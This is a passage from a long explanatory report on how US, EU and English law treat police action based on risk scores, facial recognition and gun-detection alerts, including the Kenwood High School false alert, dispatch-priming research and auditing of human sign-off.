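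Officers often act on facts that only a colleague knows. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police in Kentucky stopped a man because police in Ohio had circulated a flyer seeking him over a robbery. The Supreme Court upheld the stop. The Kentucky officers did not have to know the evidence, as long as the officers who issued the flyer had reasonable suspicion. Otherwise, the stop would have been unlawful, even if the Kentucky officers sincerely trusted the flyer.

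Under this rule, a supervisor's approval adds nothing to the legality of a stop. A court examines the facts known to the source of the message. In *Hensley*, that source was an officer who could explain in court why he had issued the flyer. If a risk engine produced the message, there may be nobody who can explain it, especially if the vendor keeps the weights secret. It is unsettled whether a court should treat a program's output as a fellow officer's knowledge.

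English law requires more of the arresting officer. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion. These can come from a briefing, and the Lords accepted a rather thin one in that case, but a superior's order to make an arrest is not enough. If a dispatcher tells two officers only that a supervisor has approved an arrest, the arrest may be lawful in the United States, provided the supervisor had good evidence. It would be unlawful in England because the officers have been given no grounds to suspect the person.

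### Can the software's output supply it?

The leading American case on an unchecked alert is *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2014. One night in 2009, a plate reader on a patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's Lexus, which produced the plate number of a stolen truck. The officers in the car could not read the plate in the blurred photograph, but they radioed the alert to colleagues. A sergeant who heard it pulled up behind Green at a red light, where he could see her plate clearly but did not compare it with the alert. Several officers then pointed guns at her while she knelt in handcuffs.

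The city agreed that an unconfirmed alert did not by itself amount to reasonable suspicion, but argued that the sergeant could assume the officers in the patrol car had confirmed it. The trial judge ruled for the city without a trial. The appeals court reversed that ruling and held that a jury could find the assumption unreasonable. A jury could also find that the stop had become an arrest without probable cause and that the officers had used excessive force. The decision established, for the nine western states the court covers, that an officer who relies on someone else's verification runs a legal risk if nobody has said they verified anything. The court did not rule that the stop itself was unlawful.

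A tip that identifies the right person may still not justify a search. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers frisked a teenager who matched the description and found a gun. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the search was unlawful and that finding the gun did not change this. The caller had described the right person, but a tip must also be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", and the police had no way to judge how the caller knew about the gun.

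Fourteen years later the court upheld a stop based on a phoned tip. In *Navarette v. California*, a woman called the emergency number to report that a pickup had just run her off the road, and gave its plate. Officers followed the truck for five minutes, saw nothing wrong with the driving and stopped it anyway. They found 30 pounds of marijuana. Five of the nine justices considered the tip reliable because the caller had seen the offence, had reported it at once and had used a line on which police can trace callers. The other four thought that five minutes of faultless driving should have counted against the tip.

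Tips from travel-pattern software resemble the tip in *J.L.* more than the one in *Navarette*. According to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, the deputy who stopped Alek Schott testified that his tip came from a man he knew only as "Kiki". He believed Kiki worked at an intelligence-sharing centre in Laredo. STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver’s Rights* (2026) reports that Kiki's information described the trip as a "one-day turnaround". The tip was right about where Schott had been, but nobody had claimed to see him commit a crime. Police could reply that a government analyst is more accountable than an anonymous caller, and that *United States v. Arvizu* (2002) allows a border agent to combine several innocent-looking details into reasonable suspicion. That argument is stronger when the analyst can say how often the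 same combination has led to a smuggler.

The best evidence that software is reliable is its precision in the field. The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition alerts this year were nearly always correct, so once an officer has compared the two pictures, an alert is good evidence that a passer-by is the person on the watchlist. If that person is wanted for arrest, the officer may need little more evidence. A red rating from Beware would have been much weaker evidence because nobody ever tested what the ratings predicted.

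England's rules create a further problem for scores based on criminal records. Under Code A, the statutory code on stop and search, an officer cannot use a person's previous conviction as a reason for a search, even in combination with other factors, unless police have a description of someone suspected of carrying a particular item. The code also excludes generalisations that certain categories of people are more likely to be involved in crime. A threat index computed from old convictions and from how similar people have behaved seems to rely on both. A model that is right about a group on average gives no reason to think that one member of it has drugs in his bag today, even if, as a force might argue, a tested statistical model is better than a stereotype.

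Prosecutors can sometimes use evidence from an arrest that was based on a wrong record. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers in Alabama arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn five months earlier without updating its database. They found methamphetamine and a gun. The Supreme Court assumed that the arrest was unlawful but allowed the evidence, because the mistake was isolated carelessness by someone other than the arresting officers. The result might have been different if the police had kept their records recklessly or made false entries on purpose. A force that knows most of its alerts are misreads, as Roseville's did, would find it hard to argue that another misread was an isolated mistake.

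### When the law restricts the software itself

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's character traits. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from personal data, such as their movements or finances. Police therefore may not score a whole town's residents this way and visit those with the highest scores. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, detectives who have a witness and phone records may use software to help them assess a suspect.

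It is less clear whether the ban covers scores based on criminal records. A vendor could argue that a conviction is an objective fact, so a score that includes one does not rest solely on profiling. Critics could answer that a ten-year-old conviction is linked to the crime committed then, not to anything police are investigating now. The critics' reading fits the exception's wording better, but the point is unsettled. The ban also does not cover most forecasts about places, and the Act's preamble excludes tools that do not profile individuals, such as software that uses known trafficking routes to predict where customs officers will find drugs.

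The AI Act restricts live facial recognition more tightly. Police may use it in public places only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in crimes on a fixed list of serious offences. The country must have its own law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. London's deployments, whose watchlists each hold about 15,000 or more pictures, would be hard to fit within these limits.

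Britain has no such statute. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) describes how police run live facial recognition under their own policies, within general human rights and data protection law. The first major legal challenge came from Ed Bridges, a campaigner who believed that South Wales Police had captured his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds. The force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law". The force had not properly assessed the effect on data protection. It had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

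Under *Bridges*, a clear enough police policy could supply the legal basis for facial recognition without new legislation, and in April 2026 the High Court found that the Metropolitan Police had such a policy. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, who runs Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom officers had stopped after a false match. The judges held that the policy's criteria prevented officers from acting on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. The claimants also complained that cameras would be placed disproportionately in ethnic minority areas, but the judges rejected this because it was only "faintly asserted". A challenge with better evidence of discrimination could still succeed.

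The court considered a narrower policy than the one under which officers had stopped Thompson. After the legal action began, the force removed categories that let officers add "associates" of listed people to a watchlist, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*. The group still objects that police can deploy cameras at any "crime hotspot", a term broad enough to cover most of the city.

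The ruling also gives little guidance on when an alert justifies holding someone. The software had wrongly matched Thompson to his brother, and Ball writes that officers held him for about 30 minutes and tried to take his fingerprints. Thompson says his bank cards and passport did not convince them. The force paid to settle his damages claim over the stop, so that claim produced no ruling on whether the officers still had grounds to hold him after he showed them his documents.

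Thompson has said he will appeal. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the government has been consulting on how police may use the technology. Big Brother Watch says ministers will put a legal framework before Parliament. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that in June campaigners were still urging the Metropolitan Police to stop deployments until Parliament had legislated.

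### How a traffic offence keeps the score out of court

American police can often stop a driver flagged by a score without having to show that the score justifies the stop. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a traffic stop is reasonable if the officer has probable cause to believe the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's real motive. Police can therefore generally use a minor offence as a pretext to look for a more serious one without violating the Fourth Amendment. Choosing drivers by race can still violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. States can also set stricter rules under their own constitutions, as Washington's supreme court did in 1999.

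Under *Whren*, if a driver was speeding, the judge does not need to ask why the officer was watching that car. The score is then legally irrelevant to the stop, and prosecutors can argue that they need not disclose how it works. Parallel construction can stay secret largely because of this rule. The real reason for a stop still comes out sometimes. Tau and Burke found a federal court document in which a Border Patrol agent near San Diego acknowledged singling out a Nissan after a "targeted analysis" of suspicious travel patterns.

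The traffic offence justifies only the traffic stop. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police may not prolong a stop beyond the time needed to deal with the offence, even by a few minutes for a drug dog to arrive, unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime. To justify a longer stop, an officer may need to rely on the tip, which the defence can question. Many officers can avoid relying on it by asking for consent to a search, as the one in Kingsville did, or by pointing to something the driver said or did at the roadside.

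In Schott's case, the alleged traffic offence did not justify the stop. Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) announced that a federal jury found Bexar County liable on 28 September 2026. According to STL.News, the jurors found that deputies had stopped Schott and searched his pickup without lawful cause, and had held him too long. They awarded him the $76 he had asked for, a dollar for each minute. The deputy had claimed that Schott drifted over the fog line, the painted line at the edge of the road, but Schott's dashboard camera showed him staying in his lane. Even touching the line might not have justified the stop. John T. Floyd Law Firm's *Touching White Fog Line, No Basis for Traffic Stop* describes an earlier case in which Texas's highest criminal court held that a trooper had no objectively reasonable basis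 to stop a minivan for little more than touching the line.

Schott also had to prove that a county policy or custom caused the violations, because a county is not liable merely for employing a deputy who breaks the law. His lawyers alleged in the Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) that deputies routinely used traffic stops to search people without any basis for suspicion. The judge refused the county's request to dismiss the case before trial. The jury's finding therefore covers a county policy or custom as well as one deputy's conduct. The institute, which was on the winning side, estimates that the practice lasted four years and affected thousands of drivers.

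The jury did not decide whether police may collect plate reads or predict smuggling from them, so Cato Institute's *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* overstates the verdict by presenting it as a finding against an "unconstitutional mass-surveillance regime". If the dashboard camera had shown Schott crossing the line, *Whren* would probably have made the initial stop lawful despite the tip, although the long detention and the search would still have needed their own grounds. Drivers without a dashboard camera will find it harder to prove that a traffic offence never happened.

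Schott's lawyers plan to ask the judge, Orlando Garcia, to order the sheriff's office to stop making such stops, according to Texas Public Radio's *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff* (2026). A lawyer for the county said the county will file motions against the verdict once the court enters final judgment and will consider an appeal.

### Must a human have checked?

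The US Constitution does not generally require a person to review a program's output before police act on it. Skipping that review violates the Constitution only if it makes the police action unreasonable, as a jury could have found in *Green*. A police department may require more in its own policy, but breaking that policy does not automatically make a stop unconstitutional.

In the EU, by contrast, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the data protection law for European police, bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can authorise such decisions by law, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. The rule plainly covers arrests. But if one click by a supervisor means that a decision is no longer "solely" automated, nominal sign-off satisfies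 the directive.

A 2023 ruling about credit scores makes that reading harder to defend. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a woman's credit score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer would have no remedy, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank could not explain the score.

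A police force that accepts nearly every recommendation seems to draw strongly on its software in the same way. But the ruling interprets the EU's general data protection law, not the police directive. A high acceptance rate can also have an innocent explanation, as with VioGén. It is unsettled whether the court would treat a risk engine's output as the decision when an officer approves it.

The same court set more specific rules for checks on airline passengers in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). EU countries run passenger records through software to look for terrorists and serious criminals, and the law already required a person to review each match. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were wrong matches, a precision of at most 17%. It therefore required countries to give reviewers clear, objective criteria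 for deciding whether a match points to someone who may be involved in serious crime. Reviewers must keep records so that others can check whether they acted lawfully, and their conclusion takes precedence over the software's. The court also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human involvement.

This is the clearest legal description of a real check in any of the three jurisdictions. A reviewer who must apply criteria and record how she applied them can't easily approve a match without looking at it. But the ruling concerns passenger data, and courts have yet to decide how much of it applies to a threat score.

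Article 14 of the AI Act will add requirements for high-risk systems, which include many police tools that assess people. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police are exempt from the two-person rule only if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate for them, so a commander can't waive it just because a second check would take too long.

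Article 14 does not yet bind police. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed most of them, including those for police tools, to 2 December 2027. The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling and the limits on live facial recognition already apply.

Britain's equivalent test is "meaningful human involvement", which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote into the rules for police. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further or set a minimum time for human review, but ministers can specify what does and doesn't count.

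Under the Act, clicking to approve a software decision no longer seems enough to make it a human one. But police may now take many significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person, let them contest the decision and offer human intervention. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as face templates, police also need the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the automated decision. For less sensitive data, a force can withhold even the ordinary safeguards if they would prejudice an investigation, provided that a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. Reconsideration can't undo a search that police have already carried out, though it can lead them to correct a database entry.

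British judges have also doubted that human review is enough to correct a flawed system. In *Bridges*, South Wales Police pointed out that an officer always reviewed a facial recognition match before police approached anyone. The Court of Appeal replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying faces, so the force still had a duty to investigate whether its software was biased.

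### A red score, a face match and 30 seconds

In an invented case, a live camera outside a railway station matches a passer-by with the custody photograph of a man who has two old drug convictions and no warrant out for him. The risk engine rates him red, mostly because of the convictions, and an analyst has flagged his cash deposits as typical of a dealer. A supervisor sees this in one line on her screen and approves a search after 30 seconds without opening any of the records. Two officers handcuff the man, search his bag for drugs and find nothing.

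| Question | United States | European Union | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ground do the officers need? | Reasonable suspicion to stop him, and normally probable cause to search the bag | Whatever national police law requires | Reasonable grounds, held by the searching officer, to suspect he has drugs |
| Can the red score supply it? | Very unlikely alone | No, if it rests solely on profiling | Very unlikely, because of Code A |
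| Must a human have checked? | No general rule | Yes, unless a law authorises an automated decision with safeguards | Yes where face data is used, unless he consents or a law authorises otherwise |
| Does the 30-second approval matter? | Only if it made the action unreasonable | Yes, because the decision may count as solely automated | Yes, because her involvement may not be meaningful |

The American search was probably unlawful, though not because of the 30 seconds. The face match shows at most who the man is. The convictions are old, and most people with that pattern of deposits may be innocent. Prosecutors would cite *Arvizu* and ask the court to consider the three items together, but the red score already includes the convictions, and none of the items concerns what is in the bag. If the analyst also knew that a detective had watched the man sell drugs an hour earlier, the search could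 be lawful even though the supervisor never opened the file. American courts disagree about whether they can combine what different officers knew if the officers never shared it with one another.

The financial flag may raise a separate problem. A 1978 federal law limits how federal agencies can get customers' records from banks, but evidence obtained in breach of it can normally still be used in a criminal trial. In Kyle Olson's case, EPIC is concerned that the agency may have violated people's statutory rights, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without knowing where the data came from.

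In an EU country, police could use the camera to look for the man only if he were a suspect in a listed serious crime, a national law allowed it and, normally, a judge had approved it. A red rating does not make him a suspect. Even if police met these conditions, he could still challenge the supervisor's approval under Article 11. His lawyer would argue from SCHUFA that the software had made the decision. The force would answer that the supervisor was free to refuse, and no ruling settles which of them is right.

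In England the search would probably be unlawful whatever the supervisor had done. If she told the officers only that she had approved it, they had no grounds of their own. If she passed on the whole line from her screen, they had a conviction they must disregard under Code A, a pattern of deposits that doesn't suggest he has drugs on him today, and a face match that only identifies him. The data protection claim is less certain. Thirty seconds may be long enough to compare two good photographs, but not to judge a score and a bank history when she had opened neither.

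The force would probably also argue that the officers on the street provided human involvement, because they could have decided not to search. Their involvement could be meaningful if they had seen the photographs and the records and knew they were free to refuse. The argument would be weak if the force expected them to carry out every approved search. None of the three legal systems has settled whether the decision to search belongs to the supervisor who approves it or to the officers who carry it out.

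If there were a warrant for the man's arrest, the American and English officers would need only good reason to believe that he was the man named on it. They would not need the red score or the financial flag, and the important check would be comparing his face with the photograph.

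## Sending officers and calling them back

Officers on their way to a call usually know only what a dispatcher has told them in a sentence or two, and this summary often sounds more certain than the evidence behind it. In the example of the man who scored 84, the officers at the door had been told "high risk of violence" on the basis of an old conviction and two complaints about shouting. This can happen without anyone lying. Each person shortens the message for the next, and words such as "possible" or "according to the software" are the easiest to leave out. The next person then assumes that a colleague has checked the claim. San Francisco argued that its sergeant could make this assumption before the gunpoint stop of Denise Green.

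This happened in the crisp packet case mentioned earlier, in Baltimore County, Maryland. People checked the warning and correctly dismissed it, but armed officers still came.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. Allen, who was 16 by most accounts, had a packet of crisps. The school's cameras fed images to Gun Detect, Omnilert's software for detecting objects that resemble firearms. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Entries marked with an asterisk come from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026). No court has ruled on the lawsuit's claims.

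| Time | What happened | What the message conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 7.04pm | The software flags an object in Allen's hand | A possible gun, rated 90% likely* |
| 7.04 | Omnilert's own reviewers approve the picture and the alert goes out | This looks like a gun and the school should assess it |
| 7.05–7.06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant look at the picture and cancel the alert | There is no threat |
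| 7.17 | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, with a screenshot* | A picture of a possible gun, without the cancellation |
| 7.17–7.21 | Because it is after school hours, that officer contacts the local police station | The same picture* |
| 7.21* | A dispatcher sends officers | "A suspicious person with a weapon" |
| 7.23 | The first officer arrives | |

According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

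### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The check at 7.05 was quick and correct, and police had 15 minutes to learn the result before they sent anyone. But cancelling the alert only closed it in Omnilert's system and notified the people who had received it. The cancellation had no effect on a phone call from the school to the police.

Under the school system's procedure, its safety staff validate or cancel each alert and call the police if they validate it. Other staff get alerts only "for awareness". In practice, anyone who received an alert could report it to the police. The Baltimore Banner reported that a school spokesperson at first said the principal had followed protocol by telling the school's officer. She later clarified that principals are expected to go through the central security office. A principal looking at a picture of a possible gun could make the same mistake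 about the procedure.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that Omnilert's alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal told investigators that she had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text about the cancellation. The principal also said she had tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. The Inspector General also found that the school system loses control of alerts once police are involved, WMAR-2 News reported. If the principal had noticed the cancellation at 7.18, she would have had to phone the police to stop them.

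One of the students' lawyers, Lon Engel, says the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The school system said soon after the incident that she did not know about the cancellation. The remedy depends on which account is right, because a rule against overriding cancellations won't restrain someone who hasn't seen one. The lawsuit quotes laughing texts that the principal and the school's officer exchanged afterwards, in which she thanked him "for checking". Her thanks are consistent with her believing there was still something to check, but they don't prove it.

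The police said in 2025 that officers had responded appropriately "based on the information provided at the time". That may be fair to the officers in the cars, but it is a weak defence of the department, because one of its sergeants had helped to cancel the alert and what he knew did not reach the dispatcher.

The school system retrained administrators and police partners that November. It told administrators to take concerns to its safety director or its executive director of schools, and promised annual reminders. It also accepted the Inspector General's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The investigators could not confirm that the original in-person training took place, because nobody supplied attendance logs.

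The app and a shorter list of recipients should reduce the number of people who act on a cancelled alert, but none of these changes would show a police dispatcher that school staff have cancelled one. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the lawsuit's claim that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That claim is overstated, since the procedure found the error within two minutes, but the county had no reliable way to get that result to the officers.

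### How often the alerts were right, and whether they were biased

Omnilert apologised to the students in November 2026 and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Its system in effect has a low action threshold. The company said the system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome.

The Inspector General's figures show how low the threshold is. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, then out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the school system and fewer than four needed police. Matthews points out that this does not make more than 99% of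 the alerts false positives, as the lawsuit claims, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, someone deciding whether to send armed officers needs to know how often alerts require police, and the 90% rating on Allen's crisps gives little indication of that.

An alert is even less likely to show a real gun once the safety staff have cancelled it. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 forwarded alerts show a real gun, and that the staff wrongly cancel one of those 20 along with nearly all of the other 1,980. A cancelled alert then has about one chance in 2,000 of showing a gun. The officers at Kenwood were responding to a cancelled alert, but they had heard about a person with a weapon.

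The Inspector General found no evidence of racial bias. He or she reported that the software assesses objects without considering race or gender, and that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as the crisp packet. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. He doubts the software treats dark-skinned people fairly and questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

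The finding is limited because software can ignore race and still make more mistakes with some groups, for instance if a dark object is harder to make out against dark skin in poor light. Ruling this out would require comparing false alert rates between groups, as Mansfield did for face matching. The finding also doesn't answer Davis's question about the principal, which one incident can't settle either way.

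### What a wrong warning does to an officer

Paul Taylor, a former police officer who became a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, told ABC15 that while running simulations he noticed that small pieces of early information could change whether officers used force. He then tested this in an experiment on "dispatch priming", the effect of a dispatcher's message on what officers later see and do. Force Science News' *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* reports that the participants were about 300 serving officers from 18 agencies in two American states, with an average of 11 years in the job.

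Each officer stood with a laser pistol in front of a blank screen and heard the same call about a possible trespasser, a white man peering into the windows of a house. A control group of 100 heard nothing more. Half of the others heard an update that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the other half heard that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone. A video then showed a man facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he pulled out a phone or a gun and pointed it at the officer. The choice of update was random, so differences between the groups should be due to the message.

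| Update from the dispatcher | Shot the man when he drew a phone | Shot the man when he drew a gun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

About half of the officers saw the phone, so each figure in the middle column is based on roughly 50 people. Chance is still unlikely to explain differences this large.

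The dispatcher expressed some doubt by saying "appears", but officers still shot the man with the phone more than twice as often as they did without the update. The warning also did not measurably help officers recognise a real gun, because everyone who faced one fired, whatever they had heard. Taylor also observed, but did not formally measure, that officers who expected a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun, so a false reassurance could get an officer killed.

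In the University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), Taylor says that officers tried to avoid mistakes and used the dispatcher's message to interpret what the man was doing. He rejects the idea that they simply err on the side of their own safety. Correct information greatly improved their decisions. At Kenwood, the correct information was that three people had looked at the picture and found no threat.

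The 62% is not the chance that a false report will end in a shooting, because Taylor chose an unusually dangerous moment, in which a man suddenly points something at an officer. Most people whom police approach don't do that. The officers in the study also could not step behind a car, call out from a distance or wait for colleagues, and they knew that nobody would die. At Kenwood the boys complied and nobody fired. According to the lawsuit's account in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, a departing officer thanked the boys for not running, because "that would have been a real problem". A frightened teenager might well have run, and officers who expected a gun could have taken that as confirmation.

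The experiment also used a statement about what a man was holding, not a threat score. "High risk of violence" is vaguer, so it might affect officers less, or it might affect them more because it is harder to see that a man is harmless than that his hands are empty. Until someone tests the effect of threat scores, a force should assume that a score or a colour like Beware's influences officers who hear it, even if the dispatcher adds a caution. Since every officer heard at most one update, the results don't show how well a correction works after a false report of a gun.

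### What to tell officers, and how to recall them

Taylor acknowledges that it is unrealistic to expect dispatchers to keep quiet about a possible weapon. But they can also say where the warning came from, how often such warnings are right and what nobody has checked. For an alert still under review, a dispatcher might say: "School camera software flagged a possible gun at 7.04, main entrance. Fewer than one in 100 of these need police. Nobody has reported seeing a gun. School staff are checking the picture now." For the man who scored 84, the dispatcher could say that software rates him high because of a conviction from ten years ago and two calls about shouting, and that nobody has reported violence today. Either message takes about 15 seconds to read out. Officers who hear one would know what to ask about, though nobody has shown that they make fewer mistakes.

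Alerts and cancellations should go through the same channel, and that channel has to include the police dispatcher. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. This is the most useful of the proposed remedies, because it works whichever way the report reaches the police. At Kenwood, a dispatcher could have looked up the alert at 7.21 and seen that it was no longer active, even though neither the principal nor the school's officer had passed that on. For this to work, every picture needs an alert number and a time that stay visible in a screenshot. The software could also print "cancelled" across the picture, where a person zooming in would see it.

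The committee also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule should cover only reports based on the same picture, because it could be dangerous if a teacher had just seen a real gun. That teacher has new evidence and should call the emergency number at once, whatever the status of the alert.

A stand-down, the order that calls officers back, should count as delivered only when they have acknowledged it. The dispatcher can have each car repeat the order and keep calling any that doesn't answer. Everyone else who received the alert and might report it also needs to confirm the cancellation, which is a good reason to keep the list short. If each person independently has a 5% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one misses it is 54% with 15 recipients and 14% with three. In Charles County, also in Maryland, alerts go only to the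 security team. Its director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that his district has had no false positives. He may not be counting alerts about pupils with toy weapons, which he also described. A short list would be even more useful in Baltimore County because it has many more pupils.

The passenger in a patrol car can look at the alert's picture on the way, and officers should ask the dispatcher whether the alert is still active before they get out. The Kenwood lawsuit alleges that officers had the picture but did not review it before they drew their guns. The picture showed an object in one boy's hand, yet police handcuffed all four. The committee argues that standing near someone in an alert is no reason to detain a person.

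Officers should approach the scene in a way that gives them time to spot a mistake everyone else has missed. If they stop some distance away, behind cover, they can watch the person's hands and call out instructions before they have to decide whether to shoot. How they hold their guns also matters. In a later simulator study of 313 officers, Taylor found that holding the muzzle at navel height instead of pointing the gun at the person cut mistaken shootings from 64% to 30%, KUNM reported. The lower position helped even though the officers in that scenario had been falsely warned that the person appeared to be holding a gun.

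### When the gun is real

Each of these checks can take time, and during a shooting a delay of a few minutes can lead to more deaths. *Panic buttons and phone alerts* (Bailey, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack at Apalachee High School in Georgia in September 2024, in which a gunman killed two students and two teachers. Less than a week earlier, the school had installed panic buttons, worn like identity badges. One teacher heard the school's police officer in the hallway within about two minutes of the gunfire, and the local sheriff credits the system with helping. At a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, police took 77 minutes to respond adequately to a gunman. Most of that delay came after officers had reached the building, so Uvalde is a reason not to hesitate during a shooting, but it is little help in deciding whether to check a camera alert before sending anyone.

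Looking up the alert at Kenwood would have taken seconds, but deciding whether to send officers is harder when nobody has reviewed an alert yet. The safety staff took about two minutes to cancel the Kenwood alert, and the first officer arrived about two minutes after being dispatched. If police had left as soon as the alert went out, the cancellation would have come through just as they arrived. Sending officers during the review saves time if the gun is real, but if it isn't, a stand-down has to reach them at the last moment.

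Sending officers before an alert is reviewed would also mean sending them very often. Engel puts false positives in Baltimore County at 12 a day, and a police car sent to each would be unavailable for other calls. A sensible rule is to send officers at once if someone reports shots or has seen a gun, and otherwise to wait for the reviewers. If the reviewers haven't answered within two or three minutes, officers can set out, knowing the alert is unconfirmed, and wait near the school until somebody has looked at the picture or the situation changes. The school system has to keep a reviewer on duty whenever the cameras are running, because otherwise every false alert will bring the police once the time runs out.

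Reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun, and the software will miss some guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running and did not detect the gunman's weapon before he fired. No court has decided the claim. A school that relies on the cameras still needs staff who will call the police when they see a gun, and a dispatcher who will send officers on their word even if the software has raised no alert.

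## Auditing whether approvals were real

A supervisor's name on a form shows who approved a stop, but not whether she looked at anything first. An auditor can find that out months later only if the force kept a detailed record at the time.

| What to record for each authorisation | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Score, action threshold and software version | Whether results changed after an update |
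| Which records the supervisor opened, and which she couldn't | Whether she failed to look or had no access |
| When the alert appeared and when she decided | Whether she had time to read what she opened |
| Her decision and reason, including refusals | Whether she used the evidence or repeated the score |
| What officers were told and what they did | Whether the action matched the approval |
| The outcome, including stops that found nothing | How often the alerts were right |

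The software should automatically log which records a supervisor opens and for how long, because one who approves without looking would probably fill in a form just as carelessly. Four seconds is too short to read a bank history, but a screen left open for five minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it. The supervisor's written reason should therefore mention something she could know only from the evidence, such as "the plate matches but the car is the wrong colour", rather than "high risk score", which would fit any approval.

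### Why successes alone prove little

Police often cite only their successes. Detroit's police chief, Todd Bettison, said that ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, led to 256 arrests in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter, may take a shot with a different* (2026). The share of alerts that led to an arrest depends on the total number of alerts. Assuming each arrest came from a separate alert, the share would be about 26% if there were 1,000 alerts and less than 3% if there were 10,000.

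Precision is the share of tips that prove correct, so calculating it requires counting the failures too. But officers have little reason to write up a stop that found nothing, especially if it began with a tip they would rather not disclose.

Refusals matter too, because if a supervisor rejects an alert and nobody looks further, the force never learns whether she was right. An analyst could do desk research on a random sample of her rejected alerts to estimate how many were real threats.

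### How auditors traced 50,176 gunshot alerts

ShotSpotter locates sounds and doesn't score people, but a person also reviews its alerts. When its microphones pick up a bang and software flags it as possible gunfire, an employee of the company, now called SoundThinking, listens to the recording and decides whether to send the police an alert, which goes to a dispatcher.

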